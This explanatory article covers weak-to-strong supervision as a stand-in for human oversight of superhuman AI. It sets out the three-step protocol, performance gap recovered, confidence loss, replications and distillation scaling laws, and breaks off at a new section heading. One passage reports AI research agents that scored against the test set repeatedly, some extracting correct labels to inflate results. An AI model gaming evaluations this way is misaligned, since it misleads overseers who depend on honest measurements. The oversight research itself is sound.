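# How student performance scales with teacher and student strength, and what this means for overseeing superhuman AI

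## What is weak-to-strong supervision, and what does a scaling law add to it?

Weak-to-strong supervision means training an AI model on labels, scores or critiques from a less capable source, which may be a smaller model or a person. Researchers study it because people may have to train and check AI systems that outperform them, and nobody can yet test this directly. It is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep supervision reliable when the supervised model is better than its supervisor. In 2023 a group at OpenAI proposed an experiment in which a small language model stands in for the human and a large one for the superhuman system. Other researchers have since tried to derive scaling laws from such experiments. These are formulas that use the strengths of the two models to predict how good the resulting model will be.

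### Where human judgement runs out

The standard way to shape a language model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI paper that started this line of research, describes RLHF as very effective as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, where they cannot. A human reviewer could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

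This failure is hard to notice because the training curves look normal. A rater who cannot follow the code still gives a rating, and the training procedure treats it like any other. Over time the model learns to produce what raters approve of, which matches good work only where raters can tell good work from bad.

In mathematics, for example, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on October 6, 2026, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Human checking is much slower. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on mathematics and AI, recounts how Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He then had to repair the argument, which grew to more than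 500 pages. A computer formally verified it in November 2026.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more papers that needed repairs and say this is normal in frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but the number of errors people happened to find in the first few days is a poor guide to how many remain where nobody has looked, which is the number that matters for supervision.

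In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) predict that human attention "will lose the race" to separate signal from noise in such a flood of papers. Their essay is a polemic, and much of its complaint is that even a correct proof adds little to mathematics if nobody understands it. A training signal needs only a correct verdict on each output, even if nobody understands the output, and mathematics has a resource for producing such verdicts that most fields lack.

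### Tasks with a checker and tasks without one

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Most of this work is now done in the programming language Lean. The checker is far simpler than the model that wrote the proof, but its verdicts don't get worse as the model gets better, so it is not a weak supervisor in the sense that matters here. All three of the withdrawn manuscripts came without Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, notes.

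Even with a checker, a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would never accept a proof of it. A competent reader spots this mistake at once, but other statements are much harder to read. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Of some 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

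Checking a statement is still a much smaller job than checking a proof, and the range of work that checkers cover is growing quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Quanta Magazine reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. But fewer than half of OpenAI's October papers came with any Lean code. Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, there is usually no comparable checker. No one has one for whether a program matches what its user had in mind, or whether a model's account of its own work is honest. Weak-to-strong research is about tasks that lack such a checker.

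### The three-step experiment

The teacher (or weak supervisor) is the model or person whose labels, scores or critiques train another model, called the student. Training is weak-to-strong when the teacher is less capable than the student. Usually it is strong-to-weak, as in distillation, where a company trains a small, cheap model on the outputs of a large one. Much of the research on scaling examines what changes between the two cases.

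The weak-to-strong case is hard to study because it seems to require tasks on which nobody can grade the student. Burns and colleagues got around this by choosing tasks with known correct answers, called the ground truth, and withholding those answers from the student. Their protocol has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ground truth. This is the teacher. Let it label a fresh set of examples that it did not see in training, so that its labels contain the mistakes a model of its ability really makes.
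2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the same large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when the supervision is good.

The experimenters then grade all three models against ground truth. If the student beats its teacher, they speak of weak-to-strong generalization. To express how far it got, they use the performance gap recovered (PGR):

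PGR = (student score − teacher score) / (strong ceiling − teacher score)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%. The gap between teacher and ceiling is 30 points, and the student has recovered 15 of them, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student matched its teacher, 1 if it reached the ceiling, and negative if it did worse than its teacher.

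PGR is a ratio, so it is sensitive to measurement error when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. If the teacher is at 88% and the ceiling is 90%, an error of one point in the student's measured score moves PGR by 0.5. PGR can also fall while the student improves. With the earlier teacher at 60%, a student that has a ceiling of 80% and scores 72% has a PGR of 0.6. A larger student that has a ceiling of 95% and scores 78% is six points better, but its PGR is only 0.51 because its ceiling is 15 points higher. Anyone who asks whether weak supervision "gets worse" with scale has to say whether they mean PGR or the student's score.

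PGR can also be computed only in experiments where ground truth is available, because measuring the ceiling requires it. A task that no human can evaluate has no available ground truth, so a developer who trained a superhuman model on human labels for such a task could not compute how much of the model's ability the labels had brought out.

### Why a student might beat its teacher

It is not obvious that this should work, because the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's labels. A sufficiently capable student could reproduce all of them, including the wrong ones, and so learn to predict the weaker model's output.

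The case for optimism is that the teacher needs to elicit an ability the student already has, rather than teach a new one. A large pretrained model has learned a great deal from its data before it is trained on the teacher's labels. Burns and colleagues argue that if a model can write complicated code, it should intuitively also be able to judge whether that code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only have to indicate that this judgment is the task, and labels with many mistakes may be enough for that. On this view, training tends to produce a student that judges whether the code does what the user asked, rather than one that predicts whether a small model would label the code as correct, because the first task is a simpler extension of what the student already represents.

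How well this works depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If a teacher gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong at random, a student with enough examples will still learn the correct rule, because the errors average out. Real teachers make systematic errors, which a capable student can learn. A small model, for example, gets long questions wrong, or ones where a misleading phrase suggests the wrong answer, and it makes the same mistake each time. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in weak supervision as much harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

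The elicitation argument also implies that if the teacher contributes no new knowledge, the student can at best show what it already had. That limit may be acceptable for oversight, where the worry is about models that are already very capable but whose ability nobody can direct or inspect. People want the teacher to direct that ability.

A second family of approaches aims to strengthen the supervisor. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In critique, one model points out flaws in another's work so that a human rater will notice them. In decomposition, a hard question is split into smaller ones that a person can check. These methods rely on some special structure in the problem, such as the fact that evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one. Weak-to-strong research accepts that the supervisor makes mistakes and studies how far the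 student can get beyond them. The two approaches are compatible, since a supervisor helped by debate or critique is a better teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that their setup could be used to compare both kinds of method.

### What a power law is

Most scaling laws in machine learning are power laws. In the simplest version a model's error is proportional to its size raised to a negative power:

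error = c × size^(−a)

Here c is a constant that sets the overall level, and the power is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast error falls. If the exponent is −0.3, a model ten times larger has about half the error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. Each further tenfold increase roughly halves the error again. The relation is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the line's slope is the exponent.

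Fitted laws often include a third term, an error floor that remains no matter how much size increases. With a weak teacher, an obvious candidate for this floor is the teacher's mistakes that every student copies. The three hypothetical models in the table all start at an error of 20%.

| Size relative to the first model | Exponent −0.3 | Exponent −0.15 | Exponent −0.3 above a floor of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
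| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 7% | 6% |

Differences in the exponent compound. The errors in the first two columns differ by a factor of 1.4 after one tenfold increase in size and by 2.8 after three. The last column shows how a forecast can go wrong. Someone who had only its first two entries, 20% and 12%, could fit them exactly with a power law that has an exponent of about −0.22 and no floor. That law would predict an error of 4.3% for the largest model, but the true error is 6%. For a model ten times larger, it would predict 2.6% when the true error is 5%, and the discrepancy would keep growing with size.

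### What a law adds to a single experiment

An experiment with one teacher and one student yields one number. In 2023, for instance, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. That result doesn't show what would happen if the same teacher supervised a student a hundred times larger. This matters for oversight because human ability stays roughly constant while models improve. Nobody can test the supervision of a model that does not exist yet, so predictions about it from today's models have to rest on the trend across many teacher-student pairs.

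The three-step protocol suits this purpose because it works with any pair of models and needs neither human labellers nor the most expensive systems. The models in the 2023 experiments spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Eight models spaced a factor of ten apart would cover that range and provide 28 pairs with a teacher smaller than the student. A researcher can fit a law to the smaller pairs, predict the result for the largest student, and then train that student to test the prediction. A correct prediction is evidence that the law extends one step past its data, but weaker evidence that it extends five steps, for the reason illustrated in the last column of the table.

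A scaling law can also show a trend that PGR doesn't show. Suppose the first column of the table is the error of students trained on ground truth, and the second is the error of the same students trained by a fixed teacher that is wrong 30% of the time. Across the table, the weakly supervised student goes from making as many errors as the student trained on ground truth to nearly three times as many. PGR starts at 1, drops to about 0.8 at the first tenfold step and then stays close to that, so judged by PGR alone, the supervision looks stable and fairly successful.

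## How did gains change with model size in the first weak-to-strong experiments?

In the first experiments, PGR rose with student size on language tasks, fell on chess puzzles and stayed low on reward modelling, the task closest to how companies align their models. Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and a training dataset but differ in how much compute was used to train them. A "GPT-2-level" teacher in their paper is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

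### The trend depended on the task

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of both answers, so guessing scores 50%. In the chess setting, the model reads the moves of a game and must produce the best next move. In reward modelling, it reads two replies from an assistant and predicts which one a human rater preferred. RLHF uses such a model to score the assistant's outputs during training. The data for this task came from the comparisons used to train ChatGPT.

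| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Roughly flat |
| PGR with very weak teachers and large students | Above 20% | Near zero | About 10% |
| PGR in the better cases | Often above 50%, for the largest students | Above 40%, for small gaps | Almost never above 20% |
| Passes over the weak labels | 2, with early stopping | 5, without early stopping | 1, without early stopping |

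Students beat their teachers in nearly every combination of sizes, and a better teacher helped on both language and chess. Increasing student size helped least on chess. With the smallest teachers, the accuracy curves were flat, and the shape of some curves suggests that larger students may have done worse in absolute terms.

The chess results also compare the students with the same models before any fine-tuning. Those models could already solve some puzzles because their pretraining data contained games between fairly strong players. After fine-tuning on labels from much weaker teachers, some large students solved fewer puzzles than they had before. In those cases, training on the weak labels hid ability the model already had, which is the opposite of what the elicitation argument predicts.

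PGR can also fall because the ceiling rises. In a smaller experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a network from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the images correctly, to teach two stronger vision models. The first had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7%, a PGR of 58%. The second had a ceiling of 74.9% and reached 64.2%, a PGR of 42%.

The paper leaves open why language tasks and reward modelling differ so much. One clue comes from seven of the language tasks, where the researchers gave the models five correctly answered examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning. Small models did badly, while the largest came close to their fine-tuned accuracy on many of the tasks. If five examples are enough to bring out what a large model knows, a big set of flawed labels may be enough too.

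The other clue comes from reward modelling, where the researchers trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations before training it on the weak labels, without showing it which replies people preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. The low PGR on reward modelling therefore depends partly on how well the student is prepared for the task. The three trends also come from three different training recipes (last row of the table), which is a further reason for caution.

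### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's label even when the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to counter this with an auxiliary confidence loss, an extra term that reinforces the student's own answer. For a yes-or-no question, the student normally trains towards the teacher's probability of "yes". With the extra term, the target becomes a mixture:

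target = (1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student currently gives it 0.8, plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. The confidence method first rounds the student's 0.8 to 1, then mixes it with the teacher's label. If the rounded answer has a weight α of 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the student keeps its answer. α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, so the teacher's labels dominate at the start. The cut-off for rounding moves so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes". The method is practical only for tasks with a few possible answers, which excludes most uses of language models.

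With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. For smaller students the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. This makes sense, because reinforcing a student's own answers helps only if they are much better than the teacher's.

The size of the improvement is less certain than those two figures suggest. If plain fine-tuning already recovers about half the gap, as the paper's introduction states, the improvement is much smaller. The largest students also trained with α set to 0.75 and the others with 0.5, so the curves mix the effects of size and α. However, the researchers held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks while developing their methods, so they did not get the result by tuning on the largest model.

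### Overfitting within a single pass

A weakly supervised student can overfit to its teacher's errors before it has seen any example twice, whereas overfitting usually means memorising training examples over many passes. On reward modelling, students only a little stronger than their teachers typically kept improving throughout training. When the student was much stronger, its accuracy against ground truth often rose at first and then began to drop well before the end of the first pass. More labels from the same teacher would not solve this, because a student that fitted an unlimited supply of them perfectly would only reproduce the teacher.

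To measure how much performance the student lost by training too long, Burns and colleagues checked it against ground truth during training and picked the step where it scored best. PGR at that step was about 5 points higher than at the end of training on reward modelling, and about 15 points higher on language tasks. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on held-out examples, which requires no ground truth, gained only about 5 of those 15 points.

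The confidence loss prevented much of this overfitting. For large gaps on language tasks, stopping training by ground truth rather than weak labels gained 15 points under plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. On reward modelling, the extra training on conversation text combined with ground-truth stopping raised PGR to between 30% and 40%, about the level of the other two tasks, but ground-truth stopping requires the correct answers.

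### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the teacher's wrong answers less often than smaller students did, although all of them were trained to match the teacher. One would expect the opposite, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets, including wrong ones. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when the fine-tuning data is limited.

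This is compatible with the overfitting result. For example, a large student whose accuracy peaks at 80% and then falls to 76% has picked up some of its teacher's errors, but it may still copy fewer of them than a small student that never exceeded 65%. The large students did still copy some errors. Their overall agreement with the teacher was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some of the teacher's mistakes.

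On a yes-or-no question, disagreeing with a wrong teacher is the same as being right, so less copying and higher accuracy are partly the same finding. In chess, a student can disagree with a wrong teacher and still be wrong, because a position has many wrong moves. Larger chess students also matched their teachers' moves less often, but under the weakest teachers they found hardly any more of the right moves.

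A student also copies more of its teacher's errors when they are easy to predict. In one test, the researchers added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match the labels by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The encouraging trend with size therefore holds for errors the student can't easily predict, and a model trained on vast amounts of human writing may predict human errors well.

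### Replications with open models

The basic effect has held up on language tasks. In 2024, EleutherAI's interpretability team used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach a Llama model with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on 21 of the 25 datasets, and all models were nearly perfect on the other four.

The confidence loss helped this pair much less. It beat plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another). EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a range of sizes where the 2023 curves show little benefit from the method, so the result neither contradicts nor confirms the large improvement for GPT-4. The team also tried other loss functions, filtering out suspicious labels, and having the student relabel its own training data, but none of these helped consistently.

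*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) comes closer to showing a trend with size than a single pair of models can, because it tests several sizes of GPT-2 and of Pythia, another family of open models. Students consistently did better with more capable teachers. The student beat its teacher in 10 of 12 Pythia settings when it trained with a "reverse" loss, which lets it concentrate on the answer to which the teacher assigns the highest probability.

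*EnsemW2S* (2025) reports an exception at wider gaps between teacher and student. Its method of combining several weak models into one teacher raised the teacher's accuracy in a version of the task that separates easy questions from hard ones. But when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2 and the student was GPT-2-XL or larger, the student did not improve along with the teacher. This resembles the flat chess curves, although GPT-2-XL has only about 12 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, a tiny range compared with seven orders of magnitude of compute.

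The task also matters in newer models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar teacher and student are by how much their mistakes overlap, and compares this similarity with the student's gain. Gains were larger on tasks where the two models were less similar. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between model pairs.

The reward modelling result has been the hardest to establish. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six public preference datasets, using one Llama pair and one Qwen pair. Plain fine-tuning gave PGRs from −89% to about 1,000%, rather than a steady 10%. Most of that spread comes from tiny gaps between the teacher and the ceiling. The student with a PGR of about 1,000% beat its teacher by only 0.8 points, but the ceiling was only about 0.1 points above the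 teacher.

Some of the failures are real, however. Students scored below their teachers in three of the 12 combinations of dataset and model pair, and on one dataset the Qwen student scored 3 points below its teacher. The confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning in only six of the 12. Le and colleagues also tested students on datasets the students had not trained on, and the gains were erratic. One Llama student beat its teacher by 1.7 points on the dataset it was trained on, 5.8 points on a second and 0.6 on a third.

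A result from Anthropic suggests that PGR on preference data depends as much on the training method as on the two models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), paired a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen teacher with a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the agents could score their predictions on the test set as often as they liked, and some used this to extract correct labels. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data.

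It is less clear whether such methods work on larger models. When Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training setup, the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not get a clear enough preference signal from the larger model.

### Curves without a formula

Burns and colleagues plotted accuracy and PGR against the student's compute, with one curve for each teacher, but fitted no scaling laws. They list as an open question whether such laws could reliably extrapolate across many orders of magnitude. Their plots would be hard for anyone else to fit because they give compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which OpenAI has not published. They also replace the names of the language datasets with numbers for confidentiality, and the reward modelling data is proprietary. PGR trends also differed between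 tasks, so a law fitted to the language tasks alone would have predicted that PGR rises with student size on chess, where it fell.

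## What happens when the teacher's strength is varied from above the student to below it?

In pretraining experiments, a student that only imitates a weaker teacher ends up at about the teacher's level. It can outperform the teacher for a while, but it loses this advantage with enough imitation data. Stronger teachers produce better students up to a point, after which further improving the teacher helps the student less or even harms it.

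Pretraining allows a direct comparison between teachers stronger and weaker than the student, because the procedure is the same for both. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In ordinary pretraining, it learns from the token that comes next in a text, so the ground truth needs no separate labeling. In distillation, it learns from the probabilities that a teacher assigns to every possible next token. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) describes distillation from a larger model as common in pretraining small language models.

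In pretraining distillation, unlike in the 2023 experiments, the student starts from scratch and has no earlier knowledge for the teacher to elicit, which limits how far the results carry over.

### The distillation scaling law

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) fitted a law to 697 distillation runs. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some teachers were larger than their students and others were smaller. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not from the real next token.

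The law predicts the student's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the student gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. The inputs are the student's size N, the number of distillation tokens D and the teacher's loss T:

student loss = T + (1/T^c₀) × (1 + (T/(d₁S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

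S is the loss the same student would reach if it trained on the same amount of real text. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The teacher's size and training data do not appear, because teachers with the same loss produced equally good students.

- T alone is the result of perfect imitation.
- The last factor measures the student's own limits. It shrinks as the student grows and sees more tokens, and for an unlimited student with unlimited data it is zero.
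- The factor with S in it compares the teacher with the student and lies between 0 and 1. With the fitted constants it is practically 0 when the teacher's loss is 20% higher than S, about 0.1 when the two are equal, and about 0.8 when the teacher's loss is 20% lower. The student's limits therefore hardly matter under a weak teacher and matter a great deal under a strong one.
- 1/T^c₀ makes imitation errors larger as the teacher gets better. The fitted c₀ is about 2.5.

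Take a student with 1.82 billion parameters and 36 billion tokens, which would reach a loss of 2.25 on real text. The published constants give these predictions:

| Teacher's loss | Student's predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 2.70 (weaker than the student) | 2.70 |
| 2.25 (equal) | 2.28 |
| 2.00 (stronger) | 2.18 |

Making the teacher stronger improves the student by almost as much while the teacher is weaker than the student, but by less than half as much once the teacher is stronger.

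The law fits the data to within about 1%, including when the researchers fitted it to weaker models and used it to predict stronger ones. But everything after the first T is positive, so the formula can never predict that a student will beat its teacher, which means it can't forecast any weak-to-strong generalization. Some students in the data did beat their teachers, though most of those gains were probably small, since the fit is so close.

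### When a better teacher produces a worse student

Busbridge and colleagues also found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. In every case they measured, the student's predictions differed more from the teacher's as the teacher improved. The student still benefits at first, because it imitates a better model only slightly less well, but eventually the growing imitation error outweighs the teacher's improvement. The students had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident.

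Earlier work described the gap in terms of size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) found that the best teacher was about 2.5 times as large as the student, across a range of student sizes. Busbridge and colleagues treat this as a special case that holds when each teacher has the right amount of training data for its size. They argue that the gap is in learning ability, which includes both what the student can represent and how well training finds it. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the largest teacher is not always the best in on-policy distillation either, where the teacher scores text that the student wrote.

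Larger students also learn best from stronger teachers. When Busbridge and colleagues trained a student with 198 million parameters, every teacher they tried produced a better model than the same amount of real text did. For a student with 1.82 billion parameters, only the teachers with the largest training budget did. Human supervisors, however, do not get stronger as the AI systems they oversee improve.

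### Why the lead over a weak teacher disappears

When the student was larger than the teacher, its loss went through three stages as the number of distillation tokens increased.

1. With few tokens, the student has not yet learned to predict text well, and its loss is higher than the teacher's.
2. With more tokens, its loss drops below the teacher's. This is weak-to-strong generalization.
3. With more tokens still, its loss rises again until it matches the teacher's.

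The last step follows because a larger student can represent the teacher exactly, and an exact copy has the lowest possible training loss. While data are limited, many models fit the teacher's outputs about equally well, and the student may be one that predicts real text better than the teacher does. Each additional token rules out more of these models, and once the student has seen the teacher's outputs on enough kinds of text, only a copy of the teacher still fits.

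Busbridge and colleagues point out that this argument explains where the student ends up but not why it ever outperforms the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation for a much simpler case. Their teacher is a linear rule with p coefficients, fitted to noisy data. Their student is a rule of the same kind, trained on m new inputs and the teacher's predictions for them.

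If the number of teacher predictions, m, is at least the number of coefficients, p, the predictions determine every coefficient and the student is an exact copy of the teacher. If m is smaller, many rules fit the predictions, and training selects the one with the smallest coefficients. That rule keeps only part of what the teacher learned, mostly in the directions where the inputs vary most. When the useful signal is concentrated in those directions and the teacher's error is more spread out, the student loses more error than signal and is more accurate than the teacher. With too few examples, it loses too much of the signal as well. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and error shrink together and the student cannot be more accurate than the teacher.

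The collapse also happens with a more powerful student. In a second model, where the student has more features than the teacher, Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher once the number of examples and the number of student features both exceed p. They see the language-model result as the same pattern at a larger scale, but only the shape of the curve is similar, since nobody has derived the turning point for a language model.

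### Finding the stopping point

For oversight, this means that a gain from pure imitation is temporary, and the developer has to stop training at the right time to keep it. The developer cannot use the training loss to find that time, because the loss measures the student's distance from the teacher and keeps improving while the student's real performance gets worse. The scarcity of human labels does not rule out this problem, since in the 2023 fine-tuning experiments students began to overfit to their teachers' errors within a single pass over the labels.

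The turning point is also hard to calculate in advance. Even in the linear model, it depends on how noisy the teacher's data were and how unevenly the inputs vary. Sometimes the useful values of m form two separate ranges, and an overseer who does not know the teacher's errors could not work out which one applies.

Developers who use small models to speed up the training of large ones have met a similar problem. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher model, a smaller teacher helped for only a small part of training, and larger students benefited for less time. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024) uses a small teacher only in the early phase of pretraining, so that it does not harm the large model's final performance.

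Li, Chai and Heide (2026) turned this into an explicit rule for image models in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*. They switch the teacher off permanently once the student has matched or beaten it in two consecutive tests. In their best case, the student reached 65% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark in about a fifth of the usual number of passes over the data, and its best accuracy stayed at 77.1%. With two other optimizers, the speed-up was 1.6-fold and 2.9-fold. Teachers much weaker than the student helped less.

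The rule works because Li and colleagues can compare the two models on correctly labeled images. Their student also trains on correct labels throughout, so it keeps improving after the teacher is removed. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such labels for the tasks that matter most, so they could not tell when the student had surpassed them and would have no other training signal to use once it had.

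### Weak teachers combined with real text

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied students that learn from a teacher and from real text at the same time. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and with six amounts of data from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each one taught a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The student minimized a mixture of two losses:

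loss = (1 − w) × loss on the real next token + w × distance from the teacher's probabilities

The weight w ranges from 0, which is ordinary pretraining, to 1, which is pure imitation. Lu and Liu tried six weights from 0.2 to 1 for each teacher. The table shows results for the smallest teachers, all weaker than the student. It gives perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), so lower is better. The student figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Lu and Liu report. The student reached a perplexity of 12.2 when trained on real text with no teacher.

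| Teacher's training tokens | Teacher | Student, imitation only | Student, real text and teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 21.2 | 20.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 billion | 16.3 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| 50 billion | 14.9 | 14.8 | 12.2 |
| 300 billion | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.1 |

Students that only imitated their teacher finished within about 4% of its perplexity, although they had more than twice as many parameters. With real text as ground truth, their PGR was below 0.1 in the first three rows and negative in the last. These results fit the pattern Busbridge and colleagues found.

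With real text in the mixture, the weak teachers did little to improve perplexity on text from the training distribution. They helped more on 11 other collections of text, such as legal documents and computer code, where the teacher trained on 50 billion tokens improved average perplexity by 1.6% and the one trained on 300 billion improved it by 4.4%. When teacher and student both trained on 300 billion tokens, the smallest teacher still improved perplexity on these other texts by 2.4%.

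The gains on 15 question-answering and reasoning benchmarks are less certain. The teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised accuracy by 1.3% in relative terms, or about half a percentage point. Lu and Liu also picked the best of the six weights separately for each measure, which may exaggerate gains this small.

An analysis of individual tokens shows why the weight matters. For 2% to 5% of tokens, depending on the teacher, the correct token was among the teacher's ten most likely but not among those of a student trained on real text alone. Distillation improved perplexity on these tokens by 30% to 40%. For another 2% to 4%, the correct token was among that student's ten most likely but not the teacher's, and distillation made perplexity 55% to 65% worse. A weak teacher therefore predicts some tokens better than the student does, and training on real text as well limits the damage from the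 teacher's mistakes. The best weight for weak teachers was usually 0.2, the lowest tested.

Lu and Liu also kept the smallest teacher fixed and made the student larger, training each student on 50 billion tokens. The teacher improved in-domain perplexity by 0.1% for a student of its own size, but worsened it by 0.3% for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.8% at 3.8 billion and 3.2% at 8 billion. Its effect on benchmark accuracy also fell, from a gain of 1.3% to a loss of 0.3%, while perplexity on other texts showed no clear trend. A developer could avoid these losses by dropping the teacher, but only because real text is available to train on instead.

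The main obstacle to applying these results to oversight is that real text gives the student a correct answer for every token, while a model learning a superhuman task from people would have no such answers. Its situation would be closer to that of the students in the imitation-only column, except that it would also have knowledge from its own pretraining.

### Where stronger teachers stop helping

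At the other end of the grid, the strongest teacher did not improve benchmark accuracy the most. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters raised the student's accuracy by 4.3%, the one with 3.8 billion by 3.5% and the one with 8 billion by 2.8%. The largest teacher's effect on accuracy peaked at 30 billion tokens. In absolute terms, these differences are well under one percentage point. The reversal in perplexity on other texts is somewhat firmer evidence, because perplexity is less noisy. The largest teacher's benefit to perplexity fell from 8.9% at 100 billion tokens to 7.2% at 300 billion.

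These results also limit where the law of Busbridge and colleagues applies. Under that law, a teacher affects the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found that this held for perplexity on the training distribution when the weight on the teacher was high. On other texts and on benchmarks, however, small teachers with long training often produced better students than large teachers with a lower loss. Two teachers with equal scores on one test may therefore differ in how much they help a student on another.

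### What a good teacher is worth

PGR compares a weak teacher's student with its strong ceiling, the performance it reaches when trained on correct answers. The student can also be compared with one trained by a strong teacher, which may do better still. Lu and Liu's best teachers lifted the student above its ceiling, with a perplexity up to 4.3% lower than it reached on real text alone. Busbridge and colleagues found that training on real text always catches up given enough tokens, so a PGR of 1 falls short of the best possible result only while data are limited.

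Comparing teachers with each other avoids this problem. When each teacher had trained on 50 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the 1.7-billion-parameter student's perplexity on text from outside the training distribution by 7.3%. A teacher of the student's own size improved it by 3.5%, and the smallest teacher improved it by 1.6%, about a fifth as much as the 8-billion-parameter teacher. On text from the training distribution, the 8-billion-parameter teacher improved perplexity by 3.9%, while the smallest teacher left the student slightly worse than it was with no teacher.

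## Can a student's result be predicted from the sizes of teacher and student?

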